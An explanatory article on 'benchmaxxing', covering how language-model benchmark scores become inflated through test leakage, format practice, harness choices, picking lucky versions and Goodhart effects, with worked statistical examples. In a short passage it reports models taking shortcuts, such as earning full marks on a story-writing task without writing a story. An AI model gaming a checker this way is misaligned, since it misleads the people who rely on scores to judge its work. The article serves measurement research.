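# Benchmaxxing: whether training AI models for benchmark scores distorts their development and the measurement of progress

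## What benchmark scores are and how developers use them

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Many benchmarks for language models resemble exams, with hundreds or thousands of questions, an answer key, and a percentage score. The word comes from land surveyors, who cut a horizontal groove into a surface and measured heights from it, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025).

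AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model and use scores internally to decide how to train the next one. A benchmark's target ability is the ability its makers want to measure, such as skill at repairing software. The score is only evidence about that ability. "Benchmaxxing" is the informal name for optimising a model or its test conditions for a benchmark so that the score rises more than the target ability does.

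### One task, from bug report to percentage

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used programming benchmark whose tasks come from the public history of twelve open-source Python projects. Users report faults, called issues, on GitHub, and programmers submit code changes to fix them. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, turned these reports and fixes into test tasks. Many of these tasks were unclear or unfair, so OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them and kept 500, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains.

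One of the 500 tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that a SymPy function named `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The report includes the error message and a few lines of code that reproduce the crash. The program had tried to read a variable before giving it a value. The model receives this report and a copy of SymPy's code from before the bug was fixed. It has to find the fault in the project's files and edit the code, without seeing the human programmer's fix or the tests used to check its work.

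Two groups of hidden tests then run on the edited code. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. In this example, the test gives `kernS` the same text and checks that the result equals `2*x/(x-1)`. Tests in the second group passed before the edit and must still pass, to catch repairs that break something else. The model gets credit for the task only if every test passes.

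The score is the share of the 500 tasks that a model solves. In August 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 33.2%, or 166 tasks. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by their scores.

A SWE-bench Verified score is easy to overinterpret because the tasks are narrower than OpenAI suggested when it introduced the benchmark as a test of solving "real-world software issues". In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) report that about 90% of the tasks are repairs an experienced engineer could finish in under an hour, and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. They still consider the benchmark much more realistic than earlier coding tests,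 which mostly posed isolated puzzles.

The 500 tasks are the benchmark's test set, the examples used to measure a model, as opposed to the training data it learns from. In a held-out test, developers don't use the examples to train a model or to choose between versions of it. SWE-bench Verified hides its tests from the model during the run, but that doesn't make it a held-out test, because the reports, the human repairs and the tests are all on public web pages, which developers use to train models.

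### What else goes into the number

A language model by itself only produces text. To edit files and run programs in a test, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools and controls its time limits, retries and computing resources. (Many programmers use "scaffold" to mean much the same thing.) The harness can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the harness. Brand and Denain got 33% from a DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Verified with their own tools, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with different ones.

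Companies choose the harness for the scores they publish, so two companies' scores on the same benchmark can come from quite different tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* makes the same point about every step of testing, starting with the wording of the prompt. Some outside testers therefore run every model in the same set-up, as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This makes the comparison fairer, but not perfectly fair, because developers tune their models to work with particular tools.

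A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt. Brand and Denain recommend watching it because it comes closest to what a user of a coding tool experiences. The data company Snorkel AI (2026) also reports pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, and pass^3, which requires all three to succeed.

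Nathan Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, gives the standard way to estimate these figures. A tester runs the model *n* times on a task and counts the *c* successes. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, drawn at random from the *n*, all failed. Suppose a model solves a task in 5 of 10 attempts. Its pass@1 on that task is 50%. Its pass@3 is 1 − 10/120, or about 92%, while its pass^3 is only about 8%. All three figures describe the same model, and a headline that omits the number of attempts tells a reader very little.

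Even with the harness and the number of attempts fixed, scores vary between runs because models choose their words partly at random. Lambert, who helped train the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, estimates that scores typically vary by 0.25 to 1.5 percentage points on most reasoning benchmarks. He advises treating a gap of about one point between two companies' announced scores as noise. Gaps that small are common among the top models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59, at their highest effort settings. That index combines several benchmarks, which should reduce the variation somewhat, but a one-point gap is still weak evidence for choosing one model over another.

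### Where scores enter the making of a model

Developers build a language model in stages, and benchmark scores can influence each one. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Testers therefore show it several worked examples first, or compare the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer. Developers use the scores to help decide what to include in the training data, such as how much mathematics or code.

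In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. If a new batch of examples raises the scores they care about, they have a reason to keep it.

Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a task many times, the program marks each attempt as right or wrong, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A SWE-bench task already has the required form, since it consists of a code project, a fault report and a set of tests. Lambert sees developers moving towards using the same software for training and testing. This makes it easy to train on tasks very close to the test, though they can differ from the benchmark's own questions.

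In the last stage, the company chooses which of the many versions of the model saved during training, called checkpoints, to release. Lambert says that developers use benchmark scores to choose data mixes, training settings and the checkpoint they release. By his account, labs work to raise their scores on about 50 priority tests and then publish some of the results, without disclosing which public benchmarks they used in this way and which they held out. This is one practitioner's account rather than a survey of the labs, but it explains why an outsider usually cannot tell whether a published score comes from a held-out test.

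### Who relies on scores, and which ones they see

Researchers rely on scores to justify new methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes competition on benchmarks as the "iron rule" of machine learning. Companies also use scores in safety decisions. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it was using SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether its models posed a "Medium" risk from autonomous action under the company's safety framework.

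In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes that technology chief executives also tell shareholders their companies' results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. There is less evidence about how buyers use scores. *More than Marketing?* (2024), an interview-style study of practitioners, concludes that to guide decisions, benchmarks need to cover relevant tasks and show trade-offs instead of giving one overall score.

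Regulators have begun to write benchmarks into law. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre but write in their own name, note that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in checking the accuracy and security of high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that such oversight relies on tests that miss how models "perform for the test".

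Most of these readers see only the scores that companies choose to show them. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied that choice in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They collected the main announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 from 11 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The organisations highlighted at least one benchmark for 112 of these releases and named 231 different benchmarks in total.

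Few of the 231 benchmarks allow a comparison between companies. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one organisation, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common, a 2025 American school mathematics competition called AIME, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the tenth most common in 24.5%. Companies also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once used it to show "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

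In 36 cases, the organisation reporting a score had helped to create the benchmark. Known errors in a benchmark did not seem to deter companies from using it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had official answers that conflict with published research. More than 60% of that benchmark's appearances in the announcements came after this estimate.

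Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". Their figures firmly support the claim that these benchmarks are less useful for comparing models, but are weaker evidence of companies' motives. A company may leave out a benchmark because its model did badly, or because the test is out of date or irrelevant to the product. The study covers one year and leaves out the longer technical documents in which companies often report more results. No benchmark in the 2025 sample addressed safety or bias, but that finding may already be out of date, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement includes a test of whether the model oversteps its authorised limits. The announcement still opens in the usual way, with scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 99.9% and 100% on two other tests.

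### The case for a flawed tool

Hardt accepts nearly all the standard criticisms of benchmarks but still defends what they have achieved, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should lock the test set away, because people who repeatedly check their results against it will start fitting their models to its quirks. Researchers instead published test sets online and competed on them for years.

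The field advanced, even though by that theory the results should have become worthless. The best-known case is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. In 2012 a neural network beat all other methods on it, which set off the boom in deep learning. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) compares this with a case from 1987, when poor results on a US defence agency's speech benchmark helped bring on a long slump in AI funding.

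Hardt explains the success by separating rankings from scores. Models' accuracy often changed from one set of images to another, even a similar one, but their ranking mostly stayed the same. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. Researchers could therefore use a benchmark to identify the better method even if it overstated how good every model was.

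Hardt does not think this reassurance extends fully to language models. The ImageNet-era models were trained on the same data, so comparing them was fair. Language models are trained on huge and mostly undisclosed datasets, and one may have trained on far more material resembling the test than another. A worse model can then rank higher because it "crammed better". Hardt also concedes that people noticed the success of benchmarks in hindsight. That success does not show that other ways of organising research would have done worse.

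### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments about benchmaxxing tend to combine three claims. One is that scores are inflated, meaning that part of a score, or of a rise in scores, does not reflect the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Researchers can test this fairly directly, for example by checking whether a model's score drops on new tasks of the same kind.

Even scores that aren't inflated could mislead people about a model's usefulness, which is a separate claim from inflation. A model might be able to fix 80% of small, well-described bugs in popular Python projects and still disappoint a company whose problems are large, vaguely described and in private code. Testing this claim requires comparing scores with results in actual work.

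OpenAI's reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 show how easily inflated scores can be confused with a lack of real progress. The company found that every leading model it tested could reproduce from memory some of the human-written fixes or details of the problem texts, which is evidence that scores were inflated. OpenAI also said that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real-world software development. It may be right, but a test of the models' memory cannot show whether they were also getting better at real work.

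The remaining claim is that pursuing scores changes which models get built, because companies put their effort into whatever the popular benchmarks reward. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* acknowledges that flawed tests can affect research priorities. Accurate tests could too. If all companies train their models hard for competition mathematics, the models may become excellent at it while an ability that nobody measures gets little attention. The mathematics scores would still be accurate, and testing the claim would require evidence of what developers would otherwise have built.

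## What counts as benchmaxxing and what does not

Measuring score inflation requires some agreement on which gains are real. A developer can raise a benchmark score by building a better model, training it on similar questions, picking a version that scored well by luck, or changing how the test is run. People use "benchmaxxing" to refer to different methods among these.

### Three definitions in use

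In August 2026, the voice-technology company Hume AI published a narrow definition of benchmaxxing in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic speech recognition (ASR), the software that turns speech into text. The paper defines benchmaxxing as a gain in reported performance that comes from "benchmark-specific artifacts", or accidental features of the test, and not from better transcription in general. One benchmark in the study uses recordings from the European Parliament, whose official transcripts regularly leave out the "thank you" that speakers say to the president. A model that also leaves it out scores better than one that correctly transcribes it.

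This definition classifies a gain by its source, whatever the developer did to get it. It therefore covers both leaked test answers and training that teaches a model the test's quirks. It doesn't cover luck, because a model version that happened to do well on one run hasn't relied on any feature of the test. The definition is easiest to apply where researchers can point to the artefact, such as a wrong transcript, but an inflated score on a mathematics test may have no such visible cause.

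*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from the research group GAIR, instead defines benchmaxxing by what the developer does. The term covers optimising toward a benchmark without training on its test examples. A developer might write similar examples, tune the model to the answer format or guess what the grader rewards. If the test examples do get into training, the paper calls it "benchleaking". *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues) uses "benchmaxxing" in nearly the same way, for artificial training data that resembles a benchmark without containing it.

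The GAIR definition is useful because different evidence points to each problem. A model that recites test questions that weren't in its prompt has almost certainly trained on them, while a high score that drops on new or altered questions suggests benchmaxxing. But the definition doesn't require the score to rise more than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A developer who makes a model better at mathematics by writing ten thousand practice problems has also optimised toward a benchmark. Qin and colleagues address this only indirectly, by listing scores that fail to transfer as the sign of benchmaxxing. Their examples also leave out choosing among versions of a model.

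Nick Heiner of Surge AI, a company that sells training data made by human experts, uses the word more loosely. In a conference talk, *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, Heiner (2026) says the trouble begins when training on benchmarks "deviates from what people actually care about". On his closing slide, he describes benchmaxxing as exploiting a benchmark's "misalignment with human preference". This covers conduct that the other two definitions miss or leave unclear, such as running a test under unrepresentative conditions without disclosing them.

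The term also covers accurate scores. Heiner criticises IFEval, a test of following instructions, for including requests that no user makes in earnest, such as writing a reply without commas. A model that learns to avoid commas on request has really improved at that task, but users may not need the skill. Human preference is an unreliable measure of usefulness too. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers, is one of Heiner's main examples of a gamed benchmark.

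The basic definition, optimising for a benchmark so that the score rises more than the target ability, is more workable. It includes both the developer's conduct, as GAIR does, and the failure to improve in general, as Hume AI does. It also covers changes to test conditions, such as the harness and the number of attempts. However, applying it requires first specifying the target ability, which benchmark makers often describe only vaguely.

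### Telling it apart from its neighbours

Ordinary improvement raises the tested ability as much as the score, and it usually shows up on many tests at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes how Google's Gemini 3 led on nineteen diverse benchmarks. A single "General Capability" dimension accounts for most of the differences in models' scores, because models tend to improve on many tests together. Such broad gains are good evidence of real improvement, but weaker evidence if the developer prepared for all the tests.

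*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of such preparation by estimating each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks that AI labs had optimised for and once from benchmarks they had not. The gap between the two estimates was only slightly larger than when the benchmarks were split in half at random, so the comparison gave no statistically significant evidence of gaming. This is a reason not to assume that most progress on benchmarks is fake, though an average over many tests could miss heavy inflation on one or two of them.

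Training on the test task means training on material of the same kind and format as a benchmark, without its actual test examples. The term comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024). The paper's definition includes adding question-and-answer examples to pre-training, and even choosing pre-training data by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say this is "not a malpractice". A base model learns to predict text, so it needs some further training to answer questions, which is what people want it to do.

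Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat "benchmaxxing" and "training on the test task" as synonyms. This suits their mathematical model, in which a score depends on two quantities:

score = v(θ, e)

Here θ is the model's underlying capability and e is the effort its developer puts into the benchmark. Effort is assumed to raise the score without changing θ, so all practice counts as inflation. In actual training, practice on similar tasks can also raise capability, and it is benchmaxxing only to the extent that the score rises more than capability does.

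Heiner calls leakage "the default outcome" because public questions and answers end up in training data unless a developer works hard to keep them out. Accidental leakage inflates a score but is not benchmaxxing, because nobody was optimising for the test. Some developers may train on test data deliberately. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses "benchmark gaming" for any strategic attempt to raise a model's rank, and counts training on the benchmark's own data as the most direct form. Deliberate leakage also fits the definition of benchmaxxing, but calling it leakage is clearer because investigators look for different evidence, and developers need different remedies, than for other kinds of benchmaxxing.

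Leakage and practice can be hard to distinguish. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, study "semantic duplicates", which are training examples that share the logical core of a test question but not its wording. For example, one question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The researchers found a differently written function that does the same job in the training data of the open model Olmo 3. Its author may never have seen MBPP, since programmers often write the same small functions independently. This isn't strictly leakage, but *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) warns that choosing training examples to resemble a test closely can have effects similar to memorisation.

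A developer can also raise a score without further training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one company had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before a release. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) identifies the company as Meta, which was preparing Llama 4, and reports that it published only the best result. If the variants differ in ability, part of the winner's lead is real, and the rest is luck, because picking the highest score favors variants that scored well by chance.

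The same paper warns that a developer can try different prompts and scoring settings on a public benchmark until the score looks good. Whether a change to the harness counts as benchmaxxing depends largely on whether users benefit. For example, if a company finds that a coding model does better when it can rerun its own tests, and then builds that into its product, customers gain as well. A prompt that only suits the quirks of one benchmark raises the score without helping them.

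Finally, the model may take a shortcut during the test. The blogger shash42 defines shortcuts in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* as unintended strategies that raise a score without progress on the intended ability. Heiner describes a story-writing task whose automatic checker did not test whether the answer was a story, so a model could get full marks without writing one. A shortcut inflates the score even if the developer is unaware of it. It becomes part of benchmaxxing when the developer trains for it or keeps a version of the model because of it.

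### Splitting a gain into parts

These distinctions can be written as a sum:

change in score = change in target ability + benchmark-specific gain + selection and noise

Benchmark-specific gain comes from whatever helps on this test but not with the target ability more widely, such as remembered answers or familiarity with the format. Selection and noise cover luck, including the luck that enters when a developer publishes only the best of several results. Nobody can observe the three parts directly, but a fresh test with new questions of the same kind and equal difficulty gives an estimate.

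Suppose a company replaces an older model with a newer one, and an outside tester gives both models the benchmark and a fresh test.

| | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 70 | 82 | 12 |
| Fresh test | 69 | 76 | 7 |

The benchmark score rose by 12 points but the fresh-test score rose by only 7, so 5 points of the gain did not transfer. The newer model scored 6 points lower on the fresh test than on the benchmark, but the older model already scored 1 point lower. Thankaraj and colleagues use the same subtraction in their Inflation Score, which measures how far extra training data widens the gap between a benchmark and a held-out test, compared with a model that didn't get the data. By this measure, artificial data that merely resembled a benchmark could inflate scores as much as training on the test itself.

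The 5 points combine benchmark-specific gain, selection and noise, which this one comparison can't separate. They could even be luck alone. If each test has 500 questions drawn at random from a larger pool, the standard error of the 5-point figure (roughly, how far chance typically moves it) is about 4 points, or somewhat less if both models tend to miss the same questions. With 5,000 questions in each test, it would be about 1.2 points, and the draw of questions would be unlikely to explain the result.

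One assumption behind "equal difficulty" is that a model with no special preparation for either test would score about the same on both. Testers can check this by giving both tests to people, or to models that finished training before the benchmark came out. A small fixed difference does little harm, because the subtraction removes it.

The other assumption is that the same real improvement would raise both scores equally. If a fifth of the fresh questions had wrong answer keys and the rest were much easier than the benchmark's, an unprepared model might score 70 on both tests. A much better model could then gain up to 30 points on the benchmark but only about 10 on the fresh test, and its real progress would look like benchmaxxing.

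A fresh test can also miss inflation, because its questions are the same kind as the benchmark's. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, or on reworded duplicates of them. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by just as much on the half left out of training, but it stayed flat on TrueDetective, a different benchmark in the same field. On a fresh test in the style of MuSR, the whole gain would have looked real. TrueDetective may have been too hard to register an improvement, since Olmo 3 scored close to guessing on it. Still, the 7 points in the worked example show only that the newer model does better on new questions of the same kind. If the target ability is broader, the inflation could be larger than 5 points.

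### Hard cases

A student who drills past papers before a chemistry exam learns some chemistry and also the examiners' habits. The past papers aren't the exam, so nothing has leaked. The GAIR definition, taken literally, would count this as benchmaxxing. Under the definition adopted above, it counts only if the student's marks rise more than their knowledge of chemistry.

Schools mostly accept the practice because every student can do it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a similar point about the 1968 Olympics, held in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it. Equal preparation makes a contest fairer, but a time run in Mexico City still doesn't measure a runner's speed at sea level.

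Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of new bug reports like those in SWE-bench, none of them from the benchmark. The model gets better at fixing such bugs, including ones it has never seen. This is ordinary improvement if the company says the model is now better at fixing small, well-described bugs in Python projects. But if it says the model is better at programming, the score may have risen much more than the ability it is supposed to measure.

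*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* objects to the broader claim in its title, which it finds often in research papers and companies' model descriptions. It tested general models, and versions further trained on records of work on SWE-bench tasks, on a new set of tasks built around Django. The benchmark rankings often did not hold on the new tasks, even though Django supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. The same training run can therefore count as ordinary improvement or as benchmaxxing, depending on how it is described. For benchmarks that cover only a narrow part of an ability, shash42 suggests using more accurate names.

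If a benchmark is identical to the job, there is no gap between them to exploit. A firm that wants software to sort its incoming mail might score candidate programs each month on a random sample of that month's letters. Any method that reliably raises this score also sorts the mail better. But if the firm reuses January's letters all year, a model can memorize them, and a higher score no longer guarantees better sorting.

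Some people see this as a direction for the whole field, arguing that if developers train models on every common task, it may matter little how well the models handle unfamiliar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this objection to their own work in an earlier version of their paper and call it valid. They reply that practice on known tasks may not be equivalent to handling new ones, so it should be clear which of the two a model is doing. Their reply seems right for any job whose tasks can't all be listed in advance.

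The remaining case is a developer who never sees the test but copies its format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models and found that those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones with the same pre-training compute. On MMLU, the model chooses from four lettered answers. Testers normally score two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. The newer models had no significant lead on these two.

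The researchers then rewrote ARC and HellaSwag with lettered options, and the newer models took a large lead. When the researchers scored MMLU by the probability method, the newer models' lead on it disappeared. The newer models were mainly better at multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily know more. MMLU is meant to test knowledge, so a developer who practises the format to raise the score is benchmaxxing, even without having seen any of the questions.

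A model's score after practice may still be more accurate than its score before. Models in the older Pythia family did no better than guessing on MMLU until the researchers trained them on multiple-choice questions. Once every model had the same practice, Pythia followed much the same trend as newer families with similar compute, so its original scores had understated what it could do. In such a case, the later score can be a fair measure of knowledge, while the gain over the earlier score greatly overstates progress.

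### Whether intent matters

By definition, benchmaxxing only requires that someone made choices with a benchmark in view, though accusations of it usually imply dishonesty. Chen and colleagues stress that it "need not be a sign of cheating or wrongdoing". Companies compete for rank because a high rank brings users and attention, and each has a reason to prepare for the test if its rivals might do so.

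*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses a computer simulation to explore how this could happen. In each round, simulated companies divide a budget among research, safety and product work. They start with a rough idea of what each benchmark rewards and correct it whenever a score differs from their prediction. A gap opens between scores and user satisfaction when the benchmark weighs abilities differently from users and the companies learn that spending on the benchmark raises scores faster than spending on users' needs. This can happen without any company intending to deceive anyone. Because the researchers chose the simulation's rules, the result shows that inflation can arise this way but doesn't measure how often it does.

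Outsiders can rarely establish intent from a model's behaviour. Lebryk and colleagues found that speech models reproduced errors in the official transcripts, but couldn't tell whether this came from leaked data, memorisation or choosing model versions by their benchmark scores. Suspicious conduct is a good reason to ask for an independent test, but it doesn't prove that a score is inflated. This applies to the score of OpenAI's o3 model on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI funded the benchmark, and the funding stayed secret until the company released o3. OpenAI's promise not to train on the benchmark was only verbal.

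Intent matters more for deciding how to respond. A company that unknowingly published a lucky result needs better statistics, while one that hid its worse results owes its customers an explanation. Intent makes no practical difference to someone choosing a model, because the newer model in the worked example will probably score nearer 76 than 82 on new questions of the same kind either way.

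## Why picking the highest score overstates ability

Picking the highest of several imperfect benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability, even if the developer did nothing to prepare the model for the test. Developers do this when they choose a version to release, and readers do it when they look at the top of a leaderboard.

### Goodhart's law

People often explain benchmaxxing by Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known later wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates the law with a campaign against rats in colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid a bounty for each rat tail, so rat catchers cut off the tails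 and let the rats go to breed.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people group under the name Goodhart's law. In each, someone pursues a goal using an imperfect measure of it. For a benchmark, the goal is the target ability and the measure is the score.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A score reflects both ability and luck, so selecting for high scores also selects for good luck. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, the one with the top score is the luckiest.

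Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection for high scores goes so far that the usual link between score and ability no longer holds. A little structure improves many chatbot answers, and voters on Chatbot Arena may reward it. Heiner gives an extreme example, an arena-style reply to "What time is it?" with bold text, emoji, bullet points and several options.

In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Models that know more tend to score higher on MMLU, but practice with lettered answer options also raises the score without adding knowledge. In adversarial Goodhart, a second party has different aims from the people using the score. The people who run a leaderboard want to find the best model, while a company wants its own model to come first and may enter a version built for that leaderboard.

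The mechanisms often occur together, but only the regressional one is present whenever a measure is inexact. The harm it does depends on the size of the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does not advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it works against the goal. They prove that the strong form is more likely when very large errors are rare but not negligibly rare. Luck on a test of several hundred tasks rarely moves a score by more than a few points. A loophole in the scoring is more dangerous, because a model that exploits it could get full marks without doing the tasks.

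### How much luck adds to the top score

The simplest description of a noisy test is

score = ability + error

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" For benchmarks, this means combining a model's score with what is known about models in general.

Suppose the abilities of a group of models average 70 points, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 3 points. The test's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If abilities and errors both follow a normal curve and are unrelated, then

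expected ability = 70 + (score − 70) × 3² / (3² + 2²)

The fraction is 9/13, so only about 69% of a model's lead over the average is likely to be real. A model that scores 76.5 has an expected ability of 74.5, two points less. The test isn't biased, since it underrates unlucky models as much as it overrates lucky ones, but lucky models are overrepresented among the top scores. The top scorer is still the best choice, even though its score overstates its ability, if the errors are about equally large for every model.

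An error of 2 points is realistic. If a benchmark's tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 points, so the true score could easily be 3.5 points higher or lower.

This standard error covers luck in both which tasks are in the test and how a single attempt at each turns out. The luck of a single attempt can be large on its own. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two harnesses. A model's pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words.

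Suppose a company has 27 versions of a model, each able to solve exactly 80% of such tasks. It tests each version on a separate random set of 500 tasks and publishes the best result. The best of 27 independent scores will on average be about two standard errors too high, so the company can expect to announce about 83.6% for a model that solves 80%.

Companies normally give all versions the same tasks, which reduces the effect. If the 500 tasks happen to be easy, every version's score rises, which doesn't widen the gaps between them. When the versions' errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is about 2 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors, or 2.5 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.1 points at 0.9.

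Outsiders can't easily tell which figure applies. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined five versions of a small Qwen2.5 model on two benchmarks. Across individual questions, the versions' results correlated at about 0.90. But a leaderboard that averages the two benchmarks gives equal weight to GSM8K, a mathematics test with 1,319 questions, and MMLU, which has 14,042. The smaller test is noisier, and the versions agreed less on it, so the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when the researchers treated whole MMLU subjects, instead of single questions, as the random sample. In their examples, picking the best of 27 related versions calls for the same caution as picking the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

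Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck adds to the winning score on real leaderboards. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and recorded how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then adjusted for the samples' smaller size.

Two of the 173 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard shared the lead at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated the leaders' expected score at 78.3%, so the inflation was 0.9 points. This is much less than in the example of 27 versions, because the entries differed in ability and were all tested on the same tasks. It is still larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025.

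Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was for a test with only 50 tasks. As a check, the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winners on the other half. The winners' first-half scores were too high by an average of 2.4 points, and the adjustment reduced the average error to 0.7 points. It corrects only for luck among the published entries, not for versions that a company tested in private and never submitted.

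Many rankings would be doubtful even without selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better.

### Using the same test many times

Developers don't test all their versions at once and then stop. They test, make changes and test again, often for months and on the same questions. Statistical theory allows a lot of this if they choose all the versions in advance. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard guarantee. If *k* models take a test of *n* randomly drawn questions, the chance that any of the scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

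2k × exp(−2ε²n)

On a 500-question test, there is at least a 95% chance that one model's score will be within 6.1 points of its true value. For the same chance that all the scores will be this close to their true values at once, the margin must be 8.4 points for 27 models and 10.3 for 1,000. These margins are wider than the usual error because they hold in the worst case. They grow slowly with the number of models, and the margin for 1,000 is less than twice the margin for one.

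The guarantee fails when a developer uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. Suppose a contestant knows none of the answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions and submits 100 files of random guesses. The best file will score about 56%, but the contestant can do better by using the other scores too. Reversing every answer in the files that scored below 50% brings them above 50%. Each of the 100 files is then right slightly more than half the time, and a majority vote among them will score about 64%. On new questions, the same method would get 50%.

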